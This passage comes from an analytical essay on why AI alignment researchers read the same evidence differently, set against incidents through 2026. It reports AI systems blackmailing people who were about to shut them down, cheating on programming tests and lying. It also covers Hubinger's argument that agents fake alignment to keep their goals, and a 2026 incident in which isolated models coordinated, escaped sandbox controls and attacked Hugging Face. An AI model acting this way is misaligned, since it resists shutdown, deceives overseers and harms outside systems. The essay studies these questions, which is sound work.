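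By the same numbers, if the fix had failed, her credence in "hard" would have risen to about 88% and his to only 60%. The more a success reassures someone, the more a failure should alarm them, so anyone who dismisses successes should be careful about citing failures as evidence.

The 30% and the 85% are beliefs about how well today's systems represent later ones. Years of experiments might have led one researcher to the lower figure and years of theory might have led the other to the higher one, in which case their methods caused their beliefs. But each researcher might have held their view before choosing a method.

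### Engineering and philosophy

Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* (2022) describes how engineering and philosophical approaches draw different lessons from the same facts. Engineers start from problems that are already serious or seem likely to get worse, while philosophers will consider thought experiments about behavior no current system is capable of. Field used Steinhardt's distinction in his survey.

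Engineers and philosophers both expect misaligned objectives to become a bigger problem, engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommender system and philosophers because of conceptual arguments like those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They differ more over a self-driving car that fails in unfamiliar conditions. An engineer sees this as an important type of failure, while a philosopher may expect more training data to fix it and worry instead about situations for which people could not supply data even in principle. A philosopher would therefore learn very little from a fix that an engineer would find encouraging.

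In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers consider the philosophical approach confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers consider most engineering work irrelevant to long-term safety at best. He came to the subject mostly as an engineer but ended up dissatisfied with both approaches. He thinks machine-learning systems change in kind as they grow, so some important failures will not exist in any current system and may emerge too quickly for researchers to wait until they appear. In the example, this is a reason for the experimenter to raise her 30%. But he also thinks that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far, which is a reason for the theorist to lower his 85%.

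### Two readings of GPT-3

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment in a series of online chats moderated by Soares. Yudkowsky began by saying he thought alignment was extremely difficult. Ngo considered a broad range of difficulties possible, but thought the evidence from the previous decade pointed towards an easier problem.

Both of them used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3 was simpler in design and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had predicted. He took this as a hint that abilities develop together. A system that drives red cars very well can't be far from driving blue ones, and he thought doing science and taking over the world had much more in common than people realise.

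Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But he also counted it as some evidence against Yudkowsky, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very "agentic", or inclined to pursue goals. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had needed to train language models to act in complex environments before the models could reason.

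Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 ran on a huge number of memorised, shallow patterns and was very unlike anything natural selection had built. He suspected that simply making such networks bigger would not produce AGI, because of the same lack of agency that Ngo found reassuring. So he saw GPT-3's harmlessness as weak evidence about AGI, which he expected to work differently.

Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it ruled out very little. He thought people could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover that had no wider goals, and said he would drop everything to work on one if a proof could save the world. Science worried him far more, because a scientist has to model the real world and plan experiments in it. So even impressive mathematical results from AI are weak evidence against his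 view.

Each also accused the other of a predictable bias. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will imagine they are easier to separate than they are. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to make the opposite mistake and lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who has never heard of eyes and ears and assumes that any mind must both see and hear.

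### Does a theory have to predict something new?

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed, they discussed one of Yudkowsky's mistakes. He had once heavily emphasized AI that rewrites itself to become smarter, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without that step. Ngo concluded that strong abstractions apply to the real world less cleanly than their supporters expect. He wanted Yudkowsky to be less confident about "consequentialism" too, the claim that powerful minds choose actions for their predicted results.

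Yudkowsky thought his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. He had claimed, and still believed, that self-improvement would carry AI far beyond human level, but he had not claimed that AI would reach human level that way. Ngo replied that the prediction of extinction needs a further premise, that nothing else will make the abstraction it relies on much less relevant. If that premise is false, the argument for extinction is incorrect, even if the same reasoning would be correct about another subject. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

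Ngo then asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. The theory, on which Yudkowsky's expectations about AGI partly rest, describes an agent that weighs each outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky said its predictions mostly sound like common sense, for example that people want some things more than others and act on what they think is likely. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which gets no credit for explaining why people enjoy sex because everybody already knew that they do.

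That did not satisfy Ngo, because people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen. He thought testable predictions were roughly the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky pointed out that there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and argued that anyone who refuses to theorise from them will end up using some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought having so few examples made it more troubling that the theory had not successfully predicted anything about them.

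Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has to guess which way is north and sees no point in announcing that he lacks a map. Ngo said he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so it mattered that the theory implying they were lost had weaknesses.

Soares, who was taking part in the discussion, then suggested that they had found a "meta-crux", a disagreement about which conclusions people may draw from which observations. He thought it might explain why Yudkowsky's probabilities were concentrated on bad outcomes and Ngo's were not. The two researchers in the example have a similar disagreement.

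Yudkowsky thought others didn't see what he saw because they lacked training. He complained that the typical person who disagreed with him had no experience of using deep generalisations that held up in new cases. To get his concept of utility across, he said, he would have to set exercises, perhaps a few dozen, such as taking an agent whose choices seem to break the theory and working out how to drain its money through a series of trades. If he is right, practice with a theory changes how a person reads evidence, which is a direct way for method to shape belief. A critic could accept that and still think the effect harmful, because someone who does dozens of exercises about utility-maximisers may start to see them where they don't exist. The conversation doesn't show whether such practice improves or distorts judgement, and Yudkowsky didn't report having seen it change anyone.

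They disagreed in much the same way about Covid-19. Yudkowsky cited American regulators' ban on hospitals using their own virus tests, and expected governments to handle AI with similar incompetence. Ngo answered that many countries had imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity, so one could equally conclude that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous cost. He was arguing that Yudkowsky picked out the pessimistic interpretations, and didn't offer this as his main prediction. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not seen the lockdowns coming.

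Proving theorems and training networks teach people little about pandemic policy, so a difference that also shows up there may come from something broader than research method, such as temperament or a general view of how competent institutions are. This is only weak evidence for a common cause, since it concerns two people in one conversation.

### How much can anyone learn in advance?

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares assessed whether each of more than a dozen research proposals dealt with the sharp left turn, when a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour does not. He wrote much of the essay as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them.

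One proposal was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares compared this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution. An observer might decode the visual cortex quite well and keep succeeding up to the primates, but the tools would stop being much use once one species invented language and abstract mathematics. Another objection to his view was that each step of training teaches a system what people want as well as how to get things done. Soares replied that he expected many of the gains to come from outside training. Much of what modern humans can do is stored in culture and textbooks, not in their genes, so an overseer who could edit only the genes would have little control over it.

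This leaves him unmoved by results that others find encouraging. He complained that some researchers convince themselves alignment is easy because training a language model to answer moral questions is as easy as training it to explain jokes. Some had told him that if he was right, they would find out later, when ethical questions proved mysteriously harder for models than other questions. He answered that he did not expect this, or much more advance evidence than people already had.

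In the terms of the example, Soares was saying that his likelihood ratio for such results is close to one. This position is coherent, but it also limits the evidence for his own view. If well-behaved models are weak evidence that alignment is easy, then badly behaved ones of the same sort can't be strong evidence that it is hard, at least not in the way he thinks it is.

He strongly endorsed work on interpretability, so he did not simply prefer theory to experiments. But he thought interpretability would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked after the sharp left turn, the AGI's design happened to make it easy to aim at a chosen goal, and people understood the AGI well enough to aim it. He credited a few theorists supported by MIRI with working on relevant confusions, but he expected such work to take a century at the previous decade's pace. He would probably have judged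 that work more favorably if he had been reading the evidence to flatter his own school.

Christiano replied to this line of thinking in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. He also expected that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures would not force them to solve it. He thought some of the biggest questions would need unusually careful reasoning instead of trial and error.

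Christiano's first objection was that Yudkowsky conflated two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about it from failures before then. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second. For example, Yudkowsky worried that a system might behave well only in order to deceive its trainers. Christiano thought researchers could study that problem in advance and, if they solved it, go on to study any problems the deception had been hiding.

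He also doubted that training would ever have to hold up through a sudden jump from low intelligence to high, because developers would keep training systems as they gradually improved. He therefore preferred animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy. He thought humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour, though the process might fail far beyond it. If he is right, a hard problem should usually show early signs, so an experiment that finds none is real evidence against one.

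Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was confident largely because of his own experience working on the problem. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for "corrigibility", a system's willingness to accept correction, and Yudkowsky treated the idea as unworkable. Christiano considered the failure weak evidence, because society had spent so little effort on alignment and because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. Christiano, who had worked with MIRI's researchers, was in effect claiming that Yudkowsky's method had shaped his belief, but this is still a critic's guess about another person's mind. Prosaic researchers are open to a similar charge if they generalise from problems they chose for being tractable.

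Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky's predictions were vague. They tend to apply only from some later point in AI's development, which in Christiano's view made Yudkowsky's track record impossible to assess. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Christiano said that if ARC's proposals kept failing because of the same obstacle, its researchers would eventually treat it as a general bottleneck, but he did not yet see the sharp left turn that way.

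Christiano argued that if the last 20 years had supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should produce better forecasts than other people's. He offered to make predictions on any questions that Yudkowsky thought would show this, and expected to do slightly better than him. He allowed that intuition can be sound without a record of good forecasts, as a mathematician's hunch about a theorem can be. But mathematicians with opposite hunches settle their disagreement by looking at proofs, and he thought Yudkowsky should likewise be more willing to spell out his arguments.

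### Two researchers at one company

Ngo and Yudkowsky, like Soares and Christiano, differed in training, employer and method. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger are a cleaner comparison because both work on alignment at Anthropic and wrote about the same models within about two months of each other.

In the subtitle of his essay *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike adds that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Early in 2025 he was getting nervous because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied, and in test scenarios blackmailed people who were about to shut them down. He wrote an internal memo about this, which he now says did not age well.

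Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment at that time was automated auditing. One AI receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another AI judges the transcript. Between May and November 2025, misalignment scores fell with each new generation of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. Leike gave most weight to how simple the fixes were. To stop the blackmail and similar behaviour, his colleagues added some training examples, prompts for reinforcement learning, and artificial data for the reward model. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

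Leike had some evidence that the scores had not fallen only because the models had learned to recognise tests. Anthropic removed a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested. If that suspicion had been the main reason for the good scores, misbehaviour should have increased, but the final model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. Leike concluded that test-awareness had some effect but probably a minor one, and said he could not speak for other companies' models.

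Hubinger, who used to work at MIRI, agreed in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned. He then went through the problems expected to make alignment hard, asking whether researchers had encountered each one.

The first reason is that people will have to supervise systems smarter than themselves, whose work they cannot reliably check. Hubinger thought this had not really come up yet, because people could still read a transcript and see if something was wrong. The second is that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons and so behave badly in situations nobody can check. Researchers had seen this happen, but in every case they could easily tell that the model was misaligned, often because it wrote its bad intentions in its visible reasoning.

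In early 2024 he had estimated the chance that each of three routes to this second problem would prove catastrophic.

| Route to misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone produces a misaligned agent | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character that the model has learned to imitate | 10–15% | So far only easily detected cases; no new figure |
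| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world creates an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely tested; no new figure |

He worried about the imitated characters because he expected them to change as models improve. A weak model that blackmails someone seems to be copying AIs from science fiction. A much stronger one might imitate what it thinks a real misaligned superintelligence would do, and that character would hide its intentions far better.

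His argument about long tasks runs as follows:

1. Companies can make a lot of money by training models to achieve things over long periods, for example to run a business. Such tasks reward gathering resources and influence.
2. Enough of this training is likely to produce an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Most agents of that kind would pretend to be aligned, so that training does not change their goals.
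4. Once an agent is pretending, training that rewards only results no longer corrects its goals.

Hubinger thought companies had not yet done much of the training in steps 1 and 2. If he is right, the good scores of 2025 provide almost no evidence about the route that worries him most.

His one revision shows that he does respond to good news when he thinks it is relevant. The midpoint of his estimate for text training fell from 7.5% to 3%. Evidence about 2.6 times as probable if this route is harmless as if it is catastrophic would justify that change. That is modest evidence from two years in which companies greatly scaled up their models, though he had already thought catastrophe by this route unlikely.

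The two essays disagree less than their different emphases suggest. Leike described current work as alignment "on easy mode" and said that supervising superhuman systems is an unsolved problem. He also reported little progress during 2025 on supervising difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and said his team didn't know why. Hubinger thanked Leike for comments on his essay. Both researchers want AI systems to take over much of alignment research.

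Leike and Hubinger differ over how far to rely on that plan. Leike argued that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. They can check the model's work because it is in their own field. Hubinger called the plan very good but gave several reasons to keep working on the hard problems directly. The problems may arrive before AI can do the research alone, aligning the AI researcher may itself require solving some of them, and a race between companies may leave too little time at the end. So the success of simple fixes is highly relevant to Leike's plan, which depends on keeping models aligned up to roughly human level. It is much weaker evidence about whether alignment is at the Apollo level on Olah's scale, because Hubinger would have expected the fixes to work even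 if it were.

Their current methods can't explain the difference, since both study real models with experiments, and Hubinger's list of priorities is mostly experimental. His time at MIRI might explain it, but the concern about agents that pretend to be aligned goes back to work he co-authored in 2019, and it could have drawn him to MIRI. Two essays aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. But his case does show that a researcher can leave the theoretical school's best-known institution, take up experiments, and still read experimental successes much as a theorist would.

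### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

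People on the experimental side took this as seriously bad news, as they should have if good behaviour had encouraged them. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Micah Carroll as saying that if this did not convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he didn't know what would. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) listed five things she had got badly wrong before she helped to investigate the attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack, whereas she had imagined a few agents escaping separately. She called the attack a major warning shot. In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026) worried that AI systems may be both better than people at coordinating and much faster.

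Mowshowitz, a commentator who does not work at MIRI, read the results more as the theorists did. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Zvi, 2026), he described the findings as "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. The cognitive scientist Marcus was somewhat less alarmed. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he still called the incident a wake-up call, but he thought the system was trying to cheat on a test people had set it and had not formed its own goal.

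Whether the incident supports the theorists depends on which of their claims is at issue. It makes it more plausible that capable systems will evade controls and cooperate with each other in pursuit of a goal. But Soares had said that he did not expect much more advance evidence, and the incident provided a great deal of it. It also came while people could still investigate and respond, as Christiano had thought such failures would. It can reasonably make someone more worried about misalignment but less convinced that the dangerous kind will stay hidden until it is too late. A theorist could reply that people only learn about the failures that don't stay hidden.

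It should also have made the falling scores of 2025 less reassuring. According to Zvi, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat on 7.8% of its tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6%. These tests differ from Anthropic's audits, so the figures don't contradict Leike's. But they suggest that developers can nearly eliminate one type of misbehaviour while another remains common in newer, more capable models.

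Leike and Hubinger both considered the present stage manageable partly because people can still see what models are doing. Hubinger had called the known cases of misalignment easy partly because models wrote their intentions down, and Leike's plan relies on people being able to read and understand what an automated researcher is doing. If models came to solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, both men and other prosaic researchers would have reason to worry more, because their method depends on seeing failures to correct them. People would be less likely to notice if models were hiding bad intentions, though the change alone would not show that they were.

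### Did anyone say in advance what would change their mind?

When Ngo pressed him in 2021, Yudkowsky said it would contradict his model to learn that certain problems, which he thought required a search for actions that lead to high-scoring results, did not involve such a search. That is a real commitment, but refuting it would take a major discovery about how intelligence works, which no ordinary experiment on a model's behaviour could supply. He also guessed that less than five years would pass between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world. People can check this only once they agree on when roughly human-level AGI arrived.

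Ngo said he would have been less optimistic if language models could reason only after training in complex environments. As he noted, models had already learned to reason from text. His remark has become harder to assess because companies have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, and much of the recent misbehaviour has appeared in models trained that way.

A later essay, *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, tries to identify evidence that should move a sceptic. The essay argues that Claude's niceness and ability to discuss moral philosophy do nothing to answer Hubinger's argument about long tasks. But it treats language models as substantial evidence that people can build AI capable of transforming the economy without also giving it dangerous abilities, which people around MIRI had doubted. Ngo had begun his own positive case similarly in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*,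 observing that AI had met several grand challenges, including chess, with far less generality than people once thought necessary.

Even this author would update only as far as thinking that AI control and automated alignment research look viable, and still finds a 50% P(doom) reasonable. One commenter defended MIRI on the ground that its researchers were deliberately listing everything that might go wrong, so it is unsurprising that things have gone better than the list. This defence is fair to MIRI's intentions, but it makes the list harder to test, because we can't tell from a list of possible failures how many of them the researchers expected.

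Christiano was more willing to be tested and openly offered to make predictions, and some of his specific claims have held up so far. He expected AI to speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. By Leike's account, Claude went from writing little of his team's research code at the start of 2025 to writing almost all of it. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI able to solve alignment for people would have to operate in an extremely dangerous regime. Writing code and running standard experiments is far from solving alignment, so this progress doesn't refute his argument, but AI has given more useful help at lower risk than one would expect from his account. Christiano has since become considerably more alarmed about what lies ahead.

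Leike changed his mind in both directions within a year, which is to his credit. But he did not say beforehand what scores would reassure him, and in his essay he does not name any result that would make him as worried again as he was in his memo.

Hubinger comes closest to committing in advance to how evidence would change his views. He gave numerical estimates for three separate threats, lowered one after seeing new evidence, and identified the kind of training that would test the largest. He did not say how much he would lower that estimate if models trained on long tasks stayed honest, or raise it if they did not.

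He does think researchers can probably now study the question with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Before such an experiment, members of each school could write down how likely each result would be if alignment were hard, and how likely if it were easy. If theorists gave nearly the same probabilities in both cases, they would be admitting that the experiment could not change their minds. Experimenters who gave very different probabilities would have to accept a bad result as evidence that alignment is hard as readily as they would accept a good one as evidence that it is easy.

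## Researchers who changed their beliefs or their methods

Some researchers have publicly changed their beliefs about alignment, their methods, or both. Unlike the surveys, their histories include the order of events. Beliefs should change before methods if they drive them, and after methods if the influence runs the other way.

The order in which a researcher's beliefs and methods appear to change can mislead, because people usually change their minds gradually and announce it later. Someone might privately give up a belief, find new work, and only then publish the new view, which would make the new work look like the cause of the new belief. The most useful evidence is therefore what researchers wrote before they knew their beliefs or methods would change.

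### David Dalrymple's return to optimism

David Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), for almost three years until spring 2026. The programme aimed to replace trust in an AI system with proof. Researchers would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and a specification of what must not happen there. An AI that proposed a way to run the grid would have to prove that its proposal met the specification, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted to those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

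Someone might well choose this approach if they thought good behaviour in tests was not enough reason to trust a powerful AI. But in January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The new figure assumed no further progress on alignment, so it is more informative about technical difficulty than most P(doom) estimates are.

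Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, described three periods in his thinking to Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, in their *Dialogue*.

- **1999–2012:** He believed that a mind better than people at everything else would also be better at morality. MIRI's founders had started from much the same assumption.
- **2016–2023:** He believed that strategic ability and moral ability could come apart, as they had in the game-playing system AlphaZero.
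- **2025–2026:** He still thinks they can come apart, but that the most efficient way to build a capable system turns out to involve learning almost all human concepts, including what it means to be good.

He put his early optimism in writing at the time. In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he mentions comments he posted on the forum LessWrong 14 years earlier, which said he wasn't worried about AI risk because minds would be drawn towards a sophisticated set of values. He later retracted the comments. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 made him think he had underestimated how far a system could develop dangerous strategic skill without any wisdom.

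Up to this point, his history fits the idea that belief leads to method. He became pessimistic in 2016 and was running a programme on formal guarantees by 2023. But something else could have led him to that work during those seven years, and ARIA did not exist until 2023.

The order of the later events is less clear. In November 2025, about two months before he announced his new estimate, Dalrymple cancelled the second phase of the programme's machine-learning work. He wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He thought companies' general-purpose models would soon be able to use the programme's tools, so there was much less value in paying a team to build specialised models. These reasons concerned capabilities, not alignment. He also said that his old confidence had returned over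 the previous year, so he had probably begun to change his mind before he changed the programme.

Although he now mostly trusts AI, he still sees a use for formal methods, an approach designed for AI that nobody trusts. He wants large numbers of AI agents to produce formally verified hardware and software, partly to catch the mistakes and deceptions that remain and partly to protect critical systems from hostile AI.

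ARIA's term limits could also explain his departure, without reference to his beliefs. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), programme directors usually serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension. Nora Ammann, who had helped shape the programme from the start, took over, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a further shift towards cybersecurity.

Dalrymple's public statements could also give quite different impressions within a few weeks. On 7 January 2026, DigiconAsia's *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks* (2026) reported his warning that economic pressure might lead companies to deploy powerful AI before safety science caught up. The warning is compatible with a 5–8% chance of extinction, since AI could do enormous damage without killing everyone. But anyone who classified him by that interview alone would have called him a pessimist, even though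 he became an optimist that month.

### How much can conversations with a model prove?

Dalrymple's estimate fell from 45% to 6.5%, taking the midpoints of his two ranges. To move that far, he needed evidence about 12 times as probable if AI will spare humanity as if it won't. This likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 19, depending on which ends of the ranges he had in mind. Hubinger needed a ratio of only about 2.6 when he lowered his estimate for one route to catastrophe.

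Some of Dalrymple's evidence is public. He cites the falling misalignment scores, and experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave in many others. He reasons that good behaviour may spread in the same way. But he says his confidence returned "as a result of talking to LLMs". He doesn't think any benchmark captures what he has noticed. He believes a few people with more than 1,000 hours of experience, including himself, can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours.

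For these impressions alone to justify a likelihood ratio of 12, a model that was unsafe to scale up must have had less than a 9% chance of making the same impression on him. That is hard to establish, because companies train their models to give answers people like.

Alfour's main objection was that people adapt to whatever they spend time with. They pick up its associations, develop a taste for it and begin to imagine its reactions. He argued that someone who talks to language models for long enough will therefore move towards them, whether or not the models are right. Alfour told Dalrymple that he had expected him to change his mind this way.

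Dalrymple accepted much of this. He said he would have stayed away from language models if he had been trying to protect his own judgement, and that his 2024 self would have been very suspicious of his new view. He also thought some people should remain uninfluenced by the models as a safeguard. But he believed he was unusually well suited to understanding what happens inside them, which made the risk worth taking.

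They also disagreed about how to interpret the models' behaviour. Alfour found Claude Opus very deceptive, both in conversation and when it wrote code, and expected it to behave terribly if it had more power. Dalrymple compared the models to a calculus student who has grasped differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. He blamed some of the bad behaviour on reinforcement learning for coding tasks, and some on the hostile instructions developers give their coding agents. Alfour answered that even if the models had a sincere personal sense of morality, it would prove little. He argued that most human knowledge about acting well is contained in how societies are organised, and that most individuals would do terrible things with great power.

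Dalrymple thinks current models are in a "basin", meaning that they will tend to become better if they reflect on and improve themselves. Vals, a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety, also objected that a basin may have hidden exits, and that unusual training data or unfamiliar situations could push a model through one. Dalrymple replied that being in a basin only makes a good outcome more likely than not, and he still considers a 5–8% risk unacceptable.

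Dalrymple is the clearest example here of a method changing a belief. He and Alfour agree that long conversations with models changed his mind, but disagree about whether they made him better informed. These conversations were not his programme's research method, though. If working with formal proofs reliably made people pessimistic, almost three years of running a programme based on them should have made him more pessimistic instead.

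### Adrià Garriga-Alonso decides that others can finish the job

Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on interpretability at Redwood Research and then at FAR.AI, both AI safety nonprofits. While at FAR.AI, he explained his concerns in *Adrià Garriga Alonso*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute. He thought humanity would probably lose control of its future if AI systems kept developing more capable successors and nobody learned how to give them the right goals. He was trying to find out whether neural networks acquire goals, and wrote that the world was probably safer if they didn't plan or have clear goals.

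Garriga-Alonso later helped reverse-engineer a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and described how it plans its moves (*Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, FAR.AI). By the test he had set, finding planning was slightly bad news, though a small network trained on one game is weak evidence about language models.

His optimism came from the behaviour of language models instead. By late November 2025 he had published Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* (2025), which makes four main observations:

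- Models lie mostly when the situation suggests that their users want them to. In one well-known test, an AI trading agent made an illegal trade after its colleagues had put it under pressure. In another set of tests, strongly worded instructions for or against misbehaviour moved its rate to nearly 100% or nearly 0%.
- Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a lie detector and reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. They did not have to update the detector during training to stop the model from learning to fool it.
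- Models cheat on their tasks less than he would have expected from reinforcement learning, and they admit it when someone asks.
- Present models may be too weak to take over, but they are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and nobody had seen them plotting to take over there.

He also expected each aligned model to help people supervise a slightly more capable successor. He thought companies could make many mistakes and learn from them, because no single new model would be powerful enough to take over.

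In December 2025 he quit his job. He told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, because he thought current strategies would be enough. He had recorded his worry first, published his optimism years later, and then resigned. This is the clearest case here of a belief about difficulty leading to a change of work.

Even so, difficulty was only part of his reason. He told Hubinger that alignment was going well partly because Anthropic's researchers were doing a good job, and that if everyone quit, the situation would be terrible. He claimed that the field already had enough people. Under the decision rule discussed earlier, this lowers the value of one more researcher however difficult alignment is. Someone who agreed with him about the difficulty but thought the field was short of staff should have stayed.

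He did not leave alignment entirely, either. In his profile for the MATS research training programme, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that alignment is basically solved for current models. Yet he offers to supervise work on future models that have had a great deal of reinforcement learning or that keep learning after deployment. He says the strongest reasons to think alignment is still unsolved come from heavy reinforcement learning. He also proposes tools to help groups that distrust each other check what each other's AI systems are doing. He wants students who run experiments quickly and warns that his projects won't suit those who want to do a lot of theory. His new belief changed which problems he studies much more than how he studies them.

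### The objections to his argument

Readers soon offered counterexamples. One reader cited Anthropic's own finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when told to report such problems and not to write code that merely passed the tests. This finding is evidence against the claim that models behave well once they know what people want.

Another reader said that models lied to him every day, and gave the example of ChatGPT inventing quotations from a PDF. Garriga-Alonso tried the same task and got a similar failure in one of two attempts. He considered it a reliability problem but conceded that it was "a bit of an update". The reader was more worried, because the false quotations were exactly what he had been hoping to find. A third person argued that an invented answer will naturally resemble what someone asked for, so the resemblance doesn't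 show intent to deceive.

The more serious objections concern future models. In Transformer, Leike and Hubinger returned to the unsolved problem of supervising systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had been pleasantly surprised by how well basic methods of supervising such systems worked, but said that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models far exceed human ability.

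Hubinger also disputed the idea that companies can keep failing and learning. He agreed that no single new model was likely to be able to seize power. But a company will probably use each model to help build the next one, and a misaligned model could make its successor loyal to itself and leave any takeover to a later, more capable generation. If nobody noticed, the company would have no failure to learn from.

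Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso both made their arguments before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack weakens Garriga-Alonso's last observation, because large numbers of models worked together against people's safeguards. It does not refute the observation, because the agents were not trying to take over the world.

### Paul Christiano becomes more alarmed

Paul Christiano found that attack much more worrying. According to the summary in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that the main things missing were an ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles.

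By then, Christiano had changed his work several times. From 2017 to 2021 he worked at OpenAI, where he helped invent RLHF. In 2021 he founded ARC to work on theory, and from 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, while continuing to lead ARC.

Christiano's move to theory came well before his recent alarm. In 2022, a year after founding ARC, he was still arguing that Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster was unjustified. In April 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% and the probability that most people would die because of one at 11%. Fortune (2023) reported soon afterwards that a takeover was "top of mind" for him. In September 2026 he estimated, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, that the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible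 loss of control was 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. That November he called the risk of a takeover within three years "high" in the first of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto.

These numbers do not show directly how much his view changed, because the 22% had no deadline and the 15% covers only three years. A remark in the lecture allows a rough comparison. Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. In Canada cancer causes about a quarter of deaths. If AI accidents caused a share x of the audience's deaths, and cancer a quarter of the rest, AI would be the more common cause when

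x > (1 − x) / 4, or x > 0.2.

Taken literally, his remark implies a probability above 20% for something close to what he had put at 11% in 2023. He may not have meant it that precisely, and he warned the audience that any number would be a subjective opinion.

He also said that developing AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip. His worry may have grown between September and November. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reported that within two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration in AI research from 50% to about two thirds. If all of his three-year risk depended on that acceleration, a proportional increase would raise the risk from 15% to 20%.

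Most of his reasons concern speed. He thinks that once AI systems can do all of AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than nearly a decade has brought so far. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he saw AI's progress in mathematics during October as a warning of what could happen in machine learning. He believes such fast progress would make alignment harder and leave less time to correct mistakes.

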